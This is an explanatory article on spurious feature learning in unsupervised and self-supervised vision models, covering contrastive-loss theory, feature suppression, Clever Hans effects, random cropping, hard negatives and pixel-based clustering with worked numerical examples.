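# Spurious feature learning in unsupervised and self-supervised vision models

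## How can a model trained without labels learn the wrong feature?

Spurious feature learning is a model's tendency to organise its inputs by a property that often accompanies what its users care about but does not identify it in general. Suppose a collection contains photographs with and without birds, and most of the birds appear against dark backgrounds. A model that sorts the photographs into dark and light will put most of the birds in the dark group, and a person looking through that group may conclude that the model has found the birds. But the model will also put a gull against a bright sky in the light group and an empty street at night in the dark one.

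Most research on spurious feature learning concerns supervised learning, in which people attach a label such as "bird" to every training image and the training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Many vision models now learn from images alone, or from images with their web captions, and labels are added later or not at all. This label-free training is often called unsupervised learning, though the term is contested because people still choose the images. It saves the cost of labelling, but the training procedure doesn't specify that the model should recognize birds.

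The central part of such a model is the encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called the representation. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is already a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, but two such lists are close only when the same colours appear in the same places. The representation is much shorter, and training adjusts the encoder so that images the training task treats as alike get similar representations. People then use the representation for specific purposes, called downstream tasks, such as picking out bird photographs or detecting a disease. A large pretrained model that serves many downstream tasks is called a foundation model.

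To find out what a representation holds, researchers usually fit a linear probe. They freeze the encoder f, compute the representation z = f(x) for each image x in a labelled set, and fit the weights w and offset b of a rule that classifies an image as "bird" if w·z + b > 0. The rule is only a weighted sum and can compute little by itself, so a high score means that the information was already in the representation in an easily readable form. A low score is harder to interpret, because the encoder may have discarded the information or stored it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

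### The main kinds of label-free training

Contrastive learning makes two altered copies, or "views", of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring it at random. It trains the encoder to give the two views similar representations and to push the representations of different images apart. SimCLR is a well-known example. Self-distillation also matches views but does not push different images apart. One copy of the network, the student, learns to reproduce the output of a second copy, the teacher, whose weights are usually a slow-moving average of the student's. The widely used DINO encoders use self-distillation.

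A different approach hides a large share of an image's patches and trains the network to fill them in from the rest. It doesn't need a second view of the image because the hidden patches are the training target.

Clustering sorts images into groups by similarity. The groups may be the end product, as when a biologist wants to know which cell types appear in a set of slides, or the algorithm may use them as labels (pseudo-labels) and train an encoder to predict them.

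Image-text matching, the method behind CLIP, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar representations. Captions contain information supplied by people, so this method is label-free only in the sense that nobody wrote them as class labels. Anomaly detection learns from normal examples, such as undamaged bottles on a production line, and scores each new image by how far it departs from them. Some detectors compare representations, and others compare pixels directly.

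### Wrong for whom?

A spurious feature is fairly easy to define when the data has labels. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association in the training set between a class label y and an attribute a that does not really predict y. Each pair (y, a) then identifies a subgroup, such as birds on dark backgrounds or birds on light ones. This definition doesn't apply without y. If half the photographs in an unlabeled set are dark, brightness is a legitimate way to sort them.

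Statisticians who work on clustering have long faced this problem. *What are the true clusters?* (2015) argues that whether a clustering is good depends on the context and the aim, so researchers have to say what kind of clusters they want before they can judge a method. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) adds that the same data can have more than one "true" clustering, and that one that disagrees with the known grouping could be more interesting.

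Much the same holds for the literature on spurious correlations, even where labels exist. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers and finds only 12 that explain spuriousness in causal terms, as it is defined in statistics. In most of the others, a correlation counts as spurious because it fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is not what a human would use (53), and some papers give several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation counts as spurious depends more on the intentions of developers and users than on the data. Their example is a photograph of an angler posing with a catch, taken from the "tench" class of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The angler is a distraction for a fish classifier but was probably the main subject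 for whoever took the picture.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured this in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*. They trained contrastive encoders on videos of a handwritten digit moving across a background photograph, with ten digit classes and ten background classes. The first view was a sequence of frames. The second shared some properties with the first and was random in the others. They then froze each encoder and fitted linear classifiers to identify the digit and the background. Guessing would give an error rate of 90% on either task.

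| What the two views share | Digit error | Background error |
|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 16.8% | 88.6% |
| Background only | 88.6% | 51.7% |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% |
| (Supervised training, for comparison) | 3.4% | 45.3% |

The encoder that learned from shared digits is nearly useless for backgrounds, and the reverse is true of the encoder that learned from shared backgrounds. Whether either has learned the wrong feature depends on the intended task.

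A feature learned without labels can still be wrong for a particular task. If a user wants to identify birds, for example, whether brightness identifies them in next year's photographs is a factual question. But the encoder has usually been trained before anyone chooses the task. *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations* points out that developers cannot directly penalise reliance on a spurious feature during such training, because the images have no labels and nobody has specified the final task.

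### Containing, losing and relying on a feature

People often say that an encoder "has learned" a spurious feature when they mean that the representation contains the spurious feature, that it has lost the intended one, or that a classifier built on it relies on the spurious one. These situations call for different remedies. A classifier works only from the representation, so it cannot rely on a spurious feature that the representation does not contain. But a representation can contain both features, and a classifier built on it may then rely on either.

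A representation can contain an irrelevant feature without doing any harm. For example, a bird detector can work well with a representation that encodes both brightness and the presence of a bird, as long as it relies on the bird. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) study the faint traces that cameras and file compression leave in the pixels. They test separately whether an encoder contains these traces and whether the traces interfere with recognising objects. For the first test, they train a linear classifier to predict, for example, the compression setting from the frozen representation. For the second, they classify each test image by its nearest neighbours, twice. In one run, the images of the correct class share the test image's compression setting and all the others have a different one; in the other run, they reverse this. An encoder that ignores compression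 will score the same both times, so the gap between the two scores measures the interference.

The two measures can give different results. Stojnić and colleagues trained models with CLIP's method on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, in which the link between caption topic and camera settings was strong, natural or weak. Interference was consistently higher with the strong link and tended to be lower with the weak one, while results for how well a probe could read the camera settings were less conclusive. The interference score shows how prominent a trace is in the representation, but it relies on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which cannot learn to ignore part of the representation, so a trained classifier might do better.

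Losing the intended feature, which researchers call feature suppression, is worse. In the third row of the table above, the two views shared the digit and the background, so the encoder could have kept both. It kept the background, and the digit error stayed close to that of guessing. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries more information and serves as a shortcut, a rule that solves the training task using the easier feature. The digit can also suppress another feature. When the views shared the digit and its position, the encoder kept the digit at the expense of the position, and the error in locating it rose from about 4 pixels to almost 14.

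With natural photographs, models usually lose only some of the information about the relevant feature. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) traced similarity scores back to image regions. They found that SimCLR, CLIP and a related method called Barlow Twins matched pictures of fish largely by the people in them and hardly responded to the fish, which they describe as suppression of fish features. Yet linear classifiers on the SimCLR and Barlow Twins representations still told 16 kinds of fish apart with 82.2% and 83.1% accuracy, respectively. Accuracy fell to 78.6% and 75.6% when every test picture contained a person, but encoders that had lost all information about the fish could not have scored nearly as well.

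A downstream classifier's reliance on a spurious feature depends on both the labelled data and the representation. If most of the labelled birds are on dark backgrounds, the classifier can succeed by using either the bird or the background, even when the representation is good. Refitting the classifier on balanced data can correct this, but *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations* shows a case where it fails. The paper used SimSiam, another view-matching method, to train a small encoder on Waterbirds, a dataset that mostly pairs water birds with water backgrounds and land birds with land. A probe could read the background from the representation with 87% accuracy. A linear classifier fitted to balanced data, in which the background was no help, identified the type of bird correctly only 56% of the time, and 48% in the worst subgroup, where chance is 50%. No choice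 of downstream data would have made a linear classifier work well on that representation. According to earlier work cited in the paper, supervised models usually retain enough information about the bird for refitting to work.

That encoder was small and trained only on Waterbirds. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) studied three large pretrained encoders, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, and dropped a planned Waterbirds test of removing a spurious correlation because the models did not seem to have picked up the correlation in the first place. The paper does not explain why. One plausible reason is that encoders with much broader training represent birds well enough that the background offers little advantage, but the dropped test does not prove that large encoders are immune to spurious correlations.

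### Shared encoders and reassuring test scores

If a bird classifier depends on brightness, the flaw affects only bird classification, but an encoder with the same flaw can pass it on to every application built on it, including ones its developers never thought of. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. They found a similar dependence on printed text in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Text in a picture often helps to match it with a caption, so the training task itself favours relying on text, whether the pictures show trucks or chest X-rays.

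The X-ray case also shows how a good test score can hide the flaw. To imitate the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Kauffmann and colleagues merged a large, older collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had no COVID-19 cases, with a small mixed collection that supplied all of them. A classifier on PubMedCLIP's representation reached 88.6% class-balanced accuracy on held-out images. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the mixed collection was only 75.2%. It raised a false alarm on 40% of that collection's images without COVID-19, though this rate is imprecise because the test set had only 25 such images. A hospital's own X-rays would still look more like the mixed collection than like the NIH one.

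*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy example to explain why ordinary testing misses this. The researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by location. All three give the right answers on test pictures that follow the same pattern, so accuracy on those pictures doesn't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes, the network fell to random guessing because it had gone by location. Holding back a random tenth of the bird photographs for testing has the same weakness, because the birds in that tenth are also mostly on dark backgrounds.

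A right answer reached on the wrong basis is usually called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to its handler's unintended changes of posture and expression (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*). *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in its data.

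Anomaly detectors can also rely on the watermark. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained one on the same kind of horse photographs, and its scores were high on the watermark and low elsewhere. The watermark separated the images well, and nothing in the training indicated that this feature would be unwanted later. Cleaning the data would help in that case but may not in others. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) attributes such failures more to the structure of the detectors than to the data. That structure can prevent them from picking up the relevant features, however many images they get. The 2024 study gives an example from factory inspection. A detector that compared pixels directly was sensitive to fine-grained noise all over the image, and it missed 4% of defective products. When the researchers switched to a better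 method of shrinking the images, which smooths this noise away, the detector missed 26%.

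## Why does matching two views of an image favour easy features?

Before contrastive learning became common, researchers trained encoders on puzzles that a computer could make from unlabelled photographs. *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015) trained a network to predict which of eight positions one patch of a photograph occupied relative to a neighbouring patch. People find this much easier once they recognise the object, because they know that a cat's ears belong above its chin. Doersch and colleagues hoped that the network would also have to learn about objects and their parts.

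### Puzzles with unintended solutions

A network can also work out the patches' relative positions by following a line or texture from one into the other. Doersch and colleagues expected this, so they left a gap of half a patch's width between the patches and shifted each one at random by up to 7 pixels. They did not expect the network to use chromatic aberration, which occurs because a lens bends different colours of light by slightly different amounts. In some cameras, this shrinks the green part of the picture towards the centre, separating green from magenta by an amount that depends on the position in the frame. A network that detects the separation can locate each patch in the frame, which makes the task trivial. As a result, some of the patches their network treated as similar had nothing in common except their position in the photograph.

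To check this explanation, they trained a network to predict the coordinates of single patches. It was not very accurate overall, but on the best tenth of the images its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the colour difference between green and magenta raised the error on the best tenth to 0.321. Aberration varies between lenses, as *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) points out, so it is an imperfect clue, but it still interfered with training.

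Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, measured how much such shortcuts harm the learned features. Their network received nine shuffled tiles of a photograph and had to identify the arrangement. As precautions against shortcuts, they left gaps between the tiles, gave every tile the same average brightness and contrast, and shifted the colour channels slightly against each other to disguise chromatic aberration. They then dropped one precaution at a time and tested how well each resulting encoder worked for object detection on a standard set of photographs.

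| Precautions | Puzzle accuracy | Object detection (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 88% | 52.6 |
| No colour shifts | 89% | 51.1 |
| No equalising of brightness and contrast | 90% | 43.5 |
| No gaps | 98% | 47.7 |

Each omission made the network better at the puzzle and worse at detecting objects, so choosing encoders by puzzle score alone would have favoured the worse ones. The size of the puzzle gain also poorly predicted the loss in detection. Leaving brightness and contrast unchanged raised puzzle accuracy by only 2 points but lowered detection performance by 9, a larger drop than leaving out the gaps caused.

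Researchers had to discover these shortcuts one by one. In *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts*, Jenni and Favaro (2018) trained a network to tell intact photographs from ones they had damaged and partly repaired. They worried that the network would detect invisible traces of the image-processing software, so they passed the intact photographs through the same software too.

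Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) tried to automate the search in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. They placed a small network, called a lens, in front of the encoder. They trained the lens to make the puzzle as hard as possible while changing each picture only slightly. The idea is that a feature that is easy for the encoder to exploit should also be easy for the lens to remove.

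They first tested the lens on a shortcut they had planted. The puzzle was to work out how far a picture had been rotated, and they added a small arrow to the corner of every picture that gave the answer away. A classifier built on the resulting encoder recognised ten kinds of object with 17.8% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for an encoder trained without arrows. With the lens, accuracy recovered to 76.8%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, without a planted shortcut, the lens improved accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points on four puzzles. The gain can be larger with less carefully selected data. Training on frames from YouTube videos, which often contain captions and black bars, gave a worse encoder than training on ImageNet, and the lens recovered about half of the difference.

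In the rotation puzzle, the lens hid watermarks and printed text, but it also hid the eyes and noses of dogs, because all of these show which way up a picture is. Unlike watermarks, eyes and noses are useful for recognising dogs. Minderer and colleagues could not tell which shortcuts were safe to remove, because the downstream task is unknown during pretraining. They therefore ran each picture through the encoder twice, with and without the lens, and joined the two representations.

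### The colour shortcut in SimCLR

In one of the four puzzles, an early relative of contrastive learning, the lens shifted the colour of the whole picture. This suggests that the encoder had been matching pictures by their average colour.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues met the same problem when they developed SimCLR, which they described in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Two random crops from a photograph of a gull may show a wing and a patch of sky, but they usually have a similar mix of colours. Chen and colleagues plotted histograms of pixel values in several crops and found that these were enough to tell one photograph from another. When they used any single type of augmentation, the network could match the views almost perfectly but learned a poor representation. They conjectured that with cropping alone the network was comparing colour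 histograms.

"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" discouraged the network from matching views by colour by randomly altering their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and by removing the colour from some of them entirely. Increasing this distortion from one eighth to full strength raised the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. The supervised network had labels to learn from, so it presumably needed less protection against colour matching.

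Colour distortion works poorly without cropping. A probe reached only 18.8% accuracy when the views differed in colour alone, against 56.3% when cropping was added. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) attributes this to the distance between different images of the same class. A change of brightness can make a crop of only feathers closely resemble a crop from another gull, but it does much less when the crop also contains sand and sky.

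Distortion did not end the reliance on colour either. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) found that contrastive encoders were more robust than supervised ones to the kinds of distortion used in their training, but that their representations still depended more on colour. Training an encoder to ignore changes of hue also makes useful information harder to recover, such as the colour of a bird, which can help to identify its species.

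### What the training objective rewards

The history of colour distortion suggests a rule: a feature helps with matching if it survives the augmentations, so that both views have it, and if it differs between images, so that it tells them apart. The rule doesn't mention objects. It follows from the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. SimCLR and many related methods use a loss called InfoNCE or a close variant of it. For one view of an image it is

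L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₘ/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the representations of the view and its partner, the other view of the same image. It is the cosine of the angle between the two representations, so it runs from −1 to 1. The terms s₁ to sₘ are the similarities between the view and m views of other images, called negatives. The temperature, τ, is a positive number, chosen before training, that determines how sharply the loss distinguishes between high and low similarities. The fraction, p, is the partner's share of the total, and it works like the probability of picking the partner out of all the candidates. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks.

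Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, split the loss into two parts, one for each half of the rule. The first part, −s⁺/τ, falls as the partners become more alike, so it favours features that both views share. The second part, the logarithm of the whole sum, falls as the other images become less alike, so it favours features that vary across the collection. An encoder that gave every image the same representation would do perfectly on the first part but very badly on the second.

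An image's object class provides only part of the information needed to match its two views. In its largest training runs, SimCLR processed 8,192 images at a time, with two views of each, so every view had to be matched to one of 16,383 candidates. Picking one of that many takes about 14 bits of information, or 14 yes-or-no questions that each halve the field. Knowing whether a photograph contains a bird supplies at most one bit, and knowing which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes it belongs to supplies at most 10. For the rest, the encoder has to rely on details that distinguish one gull photograph from another, which may include the weather and the beach.

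Once the encoder can tell the images apart, the loss also does little to make it learn more. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, give formulas for how strongly the loss pulls partners together and pushes other images away. The pull is proportional to 1 − p, and the push on each other image is proportional to that image's share of the total. If colour alone brings p to 0.99, the pull is only a hundredth of its maximum, which leaves little training signal for learning the bird's shape as well.

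### Why a low loss is no guarantee

Robinson and colleagues say that an encoder suppresses a feature if its representations have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, so they carry no information about the feature. They say it distinguishes a feature if images with different values of that feature never share a representation. Many real encoders fall between these extremes, making a feature harder to infer without erasing it.

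In their first proposition, the number of negatives is unlimited, the features vary independently of one another, and each feature is spread uniformly over a sphere with the same number of dimensions as the representation. For any feature, there is then an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible loss. An encoder reaches this minimum if it gives the two views of an image the same representation and spreads the images evenly over the sphere, and copying any one feature does both. So an encoder that copies only colour has the same loss as one that copies only shape.

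The uniformity assumption is strong. A feature such as whether a photograph contains a bird has only two possible values, so it can't spread thousands of images evenly over a sphere. In a real collection, the encoder may have to combine several features to reach a low loss. The proposition therefore shows that the loss permits suppression, but not how often it happens or which feature will disappear. It also shows that suppression can happen without any correlation between the two features. Colour can displace shape even when every shape appears in every colour equally often, so balancing the collection would not prevent suppression.

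To see whether this happens in practice, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of synthetic images whose colour, shape and texture each take ten values. They trained seven more on photographs of objects with copies of a handwritten digit pasted over them. They then fitted a linear probe for each feature. Probes on encoders with a lower loss tended to be more accurate for colour and digits but less accurate for shape, texture and the photographed objects. Seven encoders is a small sample for a correlation, and because the settings varied, the lower loss may not have caused the errors. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that a lower loss means a better encoder.

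### Which features win

If the loss doesn't favour either colour or shape, the outcome must depend on how the network learns. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) attributes part of the effect to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to settle on simple solutions even when more complicated ones would work equally well. Colour has an advantage here because it is accessible even before training. Robinson and colleagues found that a linear classifier could read it quite accurately from a network with random weights.

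Chen, Luo and Li built datasets in which they could control the competition between features. In one, they pasted handwritten digits over ImageNet photographs and varied how much information the digits carried by changing the number of different digits. In another, they added extra channels to each photograph that contained a random number, the same in both views. The number is unrelated to the picture, but it helps a model match the two views because it survives every augmentation and differs between images. A few bits of such an easily learned feature were enough to weaken the learning of other features, and could prevent it completely, even though the photographs still contained as much information about their objects as before.

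An object's size also affects how well its features are learned. When Chen, Luo and Li placed two digits on a canvas and enlarged one, the larger digit suppressed learning of the smaller. But an image can contain several objects without much harm to learning if they are equally prominent. SimCLR encoders trained on canvases with eight digits of the same size recognised single digits with 98.9% accuracy, the same as encoders trained on canvases with one digit.

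The features an encoder learns also depend on the contrastive method. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, trained two contrastive encoders on images that combined small photographs of ten kinds of object with handwritten digits. With SimCLR, a linear classifier could identify the digit 99% of the time but the object only 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With MoCo-v2, which stores the representations of earlier images to use as negatives, it could identify the digit 98% of the time and the object 77% of the time. Both methods minimise the same kind of loss, so this fits the finding that an encoder can reach a low loss whether it keeps a feature or drops it. The comparison doesn't show which difference between the methods causes the gap.

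### How random crops reward backgrounds and central people

Cropping also influences which features the encoder learns. SimCLR's views are random crops, and Chen, Kornblith and colleagues describe two typical cases. In one, a large crop contains a smaller one, so the encoder has to match the whole scene to a detail. In the other, the crops lie side by side and may share no pixels.

Suppose a gull occupies a small area of a beach photograph. Many pairs of crops will show the gull in one view and only sand and water in the other. The encoder must still give the two views similar representations, and it can do this only by using what they share, such as the texture of the sand or the light. A background that extends across the picture appears in nearly every crop. If the background also differs between photographs, it is more useful than the gull both for matching views of the same photograph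 and for telling different photographs apart. Colour distortion hides some of this information but leaves the texture of the sand intact. In Tian and colleagues' videos, the encoder favoured the background over the digit even when both views contained the digit.

Position matters because crops overlap most in the middle. If square crops with half the width and height of the picture are placed at random, every one includes the central point. A point one tenth of the way in from the left and top edges falls inside only 4% of them, and inside both crops of a pair about once in 600 pairs. Real crops vary in size and shape, which reduces the difference, but they are always more likely to include the middle of the picture.

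Photographers tend to put people in the middle of the frame, and in a picture of an angler with a catch, the person is usually also larger than the fish. A random crop is therefore more likely to include part of the person. This may help explain why Kauffmann and colleagues found that SimCLR and Barlow Twins respond more to people than to fish, although the geometry alone doesn't prove it. CLIP, which does not learn by matching crops, showed a similar preference.

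### Making the matching harder

If easy comparisons let the encoder rely on colour alone, harder ones might force it to learn shape. One way to give harder comparisons more weight is to lower the temperature. Suppose one negative has a similarity of 0.8 to the current view and another has 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the first has about 2.7 times as much influence on the loss as the second. At 0.05, it has about 22,000 times as much, so training concentrates almost entirely on the hardest negatives, those most similar to the current view. Researchers can also select more hard negatives directly.

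Robinson and colleagues trained encoders on Trifeature with easy and hard comparisons. Those trained on easy comparisons represented colour well and the other features badly, while hard comparisons improved shape and texture but made colour worse. Their second proposition explains this trade-off. If a view, its partner and all its negatives have the same colour, colour cannot help the encoder find the partner. Any encoder that minimises the loss on such comparisons spreads the images of each colour evenly over the whole sphere, so a representation no longer reveals the colour. Hard negatives resemble the view in the features the encoder already uses, so concentrating on them promotes new features and suppresses the old ones.

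This can be useful if people know which feature they want to exclude. *SimPer* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trains encoders to measure rhythms in videos, such as a pulse. It makes negatives by playing the same clip at different speeds, so that the person's appearance stays the same and only the rhythm differs. On synthetic videos of rotating digits, the average error in estimating rotation speed by nearest neighbours was 0.09, compared with 0.98 for SimCLR. *SimPer* also changes the loss and the similarity measure, so the improvement can't be attributed to the negatives alone.

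When nobody knows which features matter, a method has to add new ones without losing the old. Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification, which makes each comparison harder by altering the representations instead of the images. It shifts the partner's representation away from that of the current view by a small amount ε, in the direction that raises the loss most, and moves each negative closer by the same amount. In the InfoNCE formula, this means subtracting ε from s⁺ and adding ε to s₁ through sₘ, so the partner must be more similar than a negative by 2ε to count as equally similar. Training minimises the average of the altered loss and the ordinary one, which encourages the encoder to keep the features it already uses and to find others.

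On Trifeature, this improved the reading of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the share of variation in one breathing measurement explained by a linear model rose from 0.566 to 0.615. For one type of emphysema, however, accuracy was 55.7% without the method and between 54.9% and 56.3% with it, depending on ε.

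Zhang and colleagues retain the old features more directly by training several encoders in succession. They train the first as usual and cluster the images by its representation. If the first encoder relied on colour, each cluster will contain images of similar colour. The second encoder's negatives come only from the current image's cluster, so it has to tell images apart by something other than colour. After further rounds, they join the representations from all the encoders to keep what the earlier ones learned.

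They also applied the method to CLIP and tested it on pairs of photographs that CLIP represents almost identically despite an obvious difference, such as a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%. The method is limited in practice because every image has to pass through all the encoders, and because the clusters shrink with each round until they can't fill a training batch. With 1.3 million images, ten clusters per round and batches of 256, for example, their rule allows no more than three rounds of clustering.

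### Do the results apply to newer training methods?

Most of these experiments used small networks, synthetic pictures and contrastive losses. Self-distillation, the method behind the DINO encoders, uses no negatives, so the two propositions don't apply to it directly. Robinson and colleagues left such methods for later research. But the first half of the rule still applies, because the student can reproduce the teacher's output for another view only with information that both views contain.

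Methods without negatives can also lose the intended feature, as happened with the SimSiam encoder trained on Waterbirds. But that encoder was small, and there seem to be few direct measurements of suppression in large self-distilled encoders. The effect may be weaker in those larger encoders, as the dropped Waterbirds test with DINOv2 suggests.

In *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that the problem extends beyond contrastive learning. They treat filling in masked patches as another form of matching, between the incomplete image and the complete one. They assume that a hidden factor, such as the background or the style of a drawing, affects the images but is irrelevant to the task. Under this assumption, they prove that an encoder trained contrastively will use the factor to judge similarity,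 and one trained to fill in patches will use it to reconstruct the image.

An encoder trained by reconstruction must represent the beach, as Qiang and colleagues acknowledge, but it must also represent the gull to fill in the gull's hidden wing. It may therefore be less likely than an encoder trained by matching to discard the gull entirely, although a classifier built on it could still rely on the beach.

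Qiang and colleagues propose training a model to estimate the hidden factor, then putting images with similar estimates in the same batch so that the factor no longer helps to tell them apart. They report better results on several tests with images that differ from those used in training. The approach resembles choosing negatives from one cluster, and it assumes that the hidden factor is irrelevant to every later task.

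## Why do some models pick out dark or bright regions instead of objects?

Some methods work directly on pixels. They group images by comparing them pixel by pixel, train a network to reconstruct them, or estimate how probable each image is. All of these sum a quantity over the whole image, and pixels that belong to an object get no extra weight. A slight change across a large background can therefore outweigh a big change in a small object.

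### How a dark background outweighs a bird

The k-means algorithm divides pictures into k groups so that each picture is as close as possible to the average of its group. It measures the distance between two pictures by squaring the difference in brightness at each pixel and adding up the squares.

In a made-up example, each picture has 100 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. A bird changes 10 pixels by 0.5, and a darker background independently changes the other 90 by 0.3. If two pictures differ in both, the bird adds 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 to the squared distance between them, and the background adds 90 × 0.3² = 8.1. The background adds more because it has nine times as many pixels, even though each one changes less.

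Suppose the four combinations of bird and background are equally common, and k-means has to form two groups. If it splits the pictures by darkness, each group contains pictures with and without a bird, and the group's average lies halfway between the two kinds. Each picture's squared distance from that average is a quarter of the squared distance between the two kinds, or 2.5/4 = 0.625. For a split by bird, the figure is 8.1/4 = 2.025. The split by darkness is the best one available. Even separating one combination from the other three, which is hardly a meaningful grouping, gives an average squared distance of 1.77, lower than the split by bird.

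K-means starts from a guess and repeatedly moves each picture to the group with the nearest average, rather than checking every split. If it starts with the birds in one group, it keeps that split, because no picture is closer to the other group's average. But people usually run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest variance, which here is the split by darkness.

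With the same changes in brightness, the bird would have to fill more than about 26% of the picture to outweigh the background. Alternatively, the background would have to vary by less than 0.17.

Real birds also move around. If two pictures have the same background but their birds are in different places and don't overlap, the squared distance between the pictures is 5.0. The squared distance from each picture to the empty scene is 2.5, so by this measure a picture with a bird is closer to the empty scene than to the other picture with a bird.

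### What edge filtering changes

One remedy is to compare edges instead of brightness. The Sobel filter, whose weights appear in *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning* (2024), is applied to the 3×3 block of pixels centred on each pixel. It multiplies the left column by 1, 2 and 1, the middle column by 0, and the right column by −1, −2 and −1, then adds the results. A second set of weights does the same for the top and bottom rows.

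The filter's weights sum to zero, so darkening all nine pixels by the same amount doesn't change the output, and a flat background gives zero whether it is light or dark. A vertical boundary where the brightness drops by 0.5 gives (1 + 2 + 1) × 0.5 = 2. After filtering, a bird against a plain sky becomes an outline on a blank background, and the shade of the sky matters only through its contrast with the bird.

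Filtering doesn't remove every effect of lighting. Halving the light on a scene also halves the difference between neighbouring pixels, so all the edges become weaker. A cast shadow also has its own edge. Waves or leaves fill a background with edges that can again outweigh the bird's.

DeepCluster, an early method for training encoders by clustering, applied this filter to its input. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a repeating cycle that passes all the images through a network, groups the outputs with k-means, and trains the network to predict each image's group. K-means compares the network's outputs rather than pixels, but at first the network's weights are random. A classifier built on a random network still reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%, and DeepCluster is meant to amplify this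 weak signal. But Robinson and colleagues found that colour is also easy to read from a random network, so the cycle can amplify colour too.

When Caron and colleagues trained DeepCluster on unfiltered images, most of the filters in the network's first layer captured only colour, but they acted as edge detectors when the training images were Sobel-filtered.

DeepCluster refills empty groups and draws training images evenly from all the groups, so the network can't succeed by giving every image the same answer. These safeguards don't stop it from grouping images by colour. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2019), who introduced a follow-up method called DeeperCluster in *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data*, acknowledge that clustering by colour solves their training task, because it produces groups of similar size that a network can easily predict. They measured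 colour variation within 3,000 randomly chosen clusters and found that clusters built on their own method's features were more uniform in colour than those built on the features of a network trained on the rotation puzzle.

They also measured how the filter affected a downstream task, recognising objects in a standard set of photographs. For an encoder trained by clustering on 20 million Flickr images, filtering raised mean average precision from 71.6 to 76.1. For a network trained on the rotation puzzle with one million images, it rose only from 69.8 to 70.4. The datasets differ in size, but the larger gain fits the idea that clustering is especially prone to rely on colour.

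Removing colour also discards useful information. *Multi-Modal Deep Clustering* (2019) tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Filtering improved the clusters when clustering was the only training task, but made them worse when the network also had to solve the rotation task. The paper attributes this to the rotation task already directing the network towards the object, whose colour then helps.

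### What a network learns by rebuilding pictures

An autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from its representation. Training usually minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, so the arithmetic of the bird example applies. If the representation can hold only one number, using it for the background's darkness leaves an average error of 0.625, while using it for the bird leaves 2.025.

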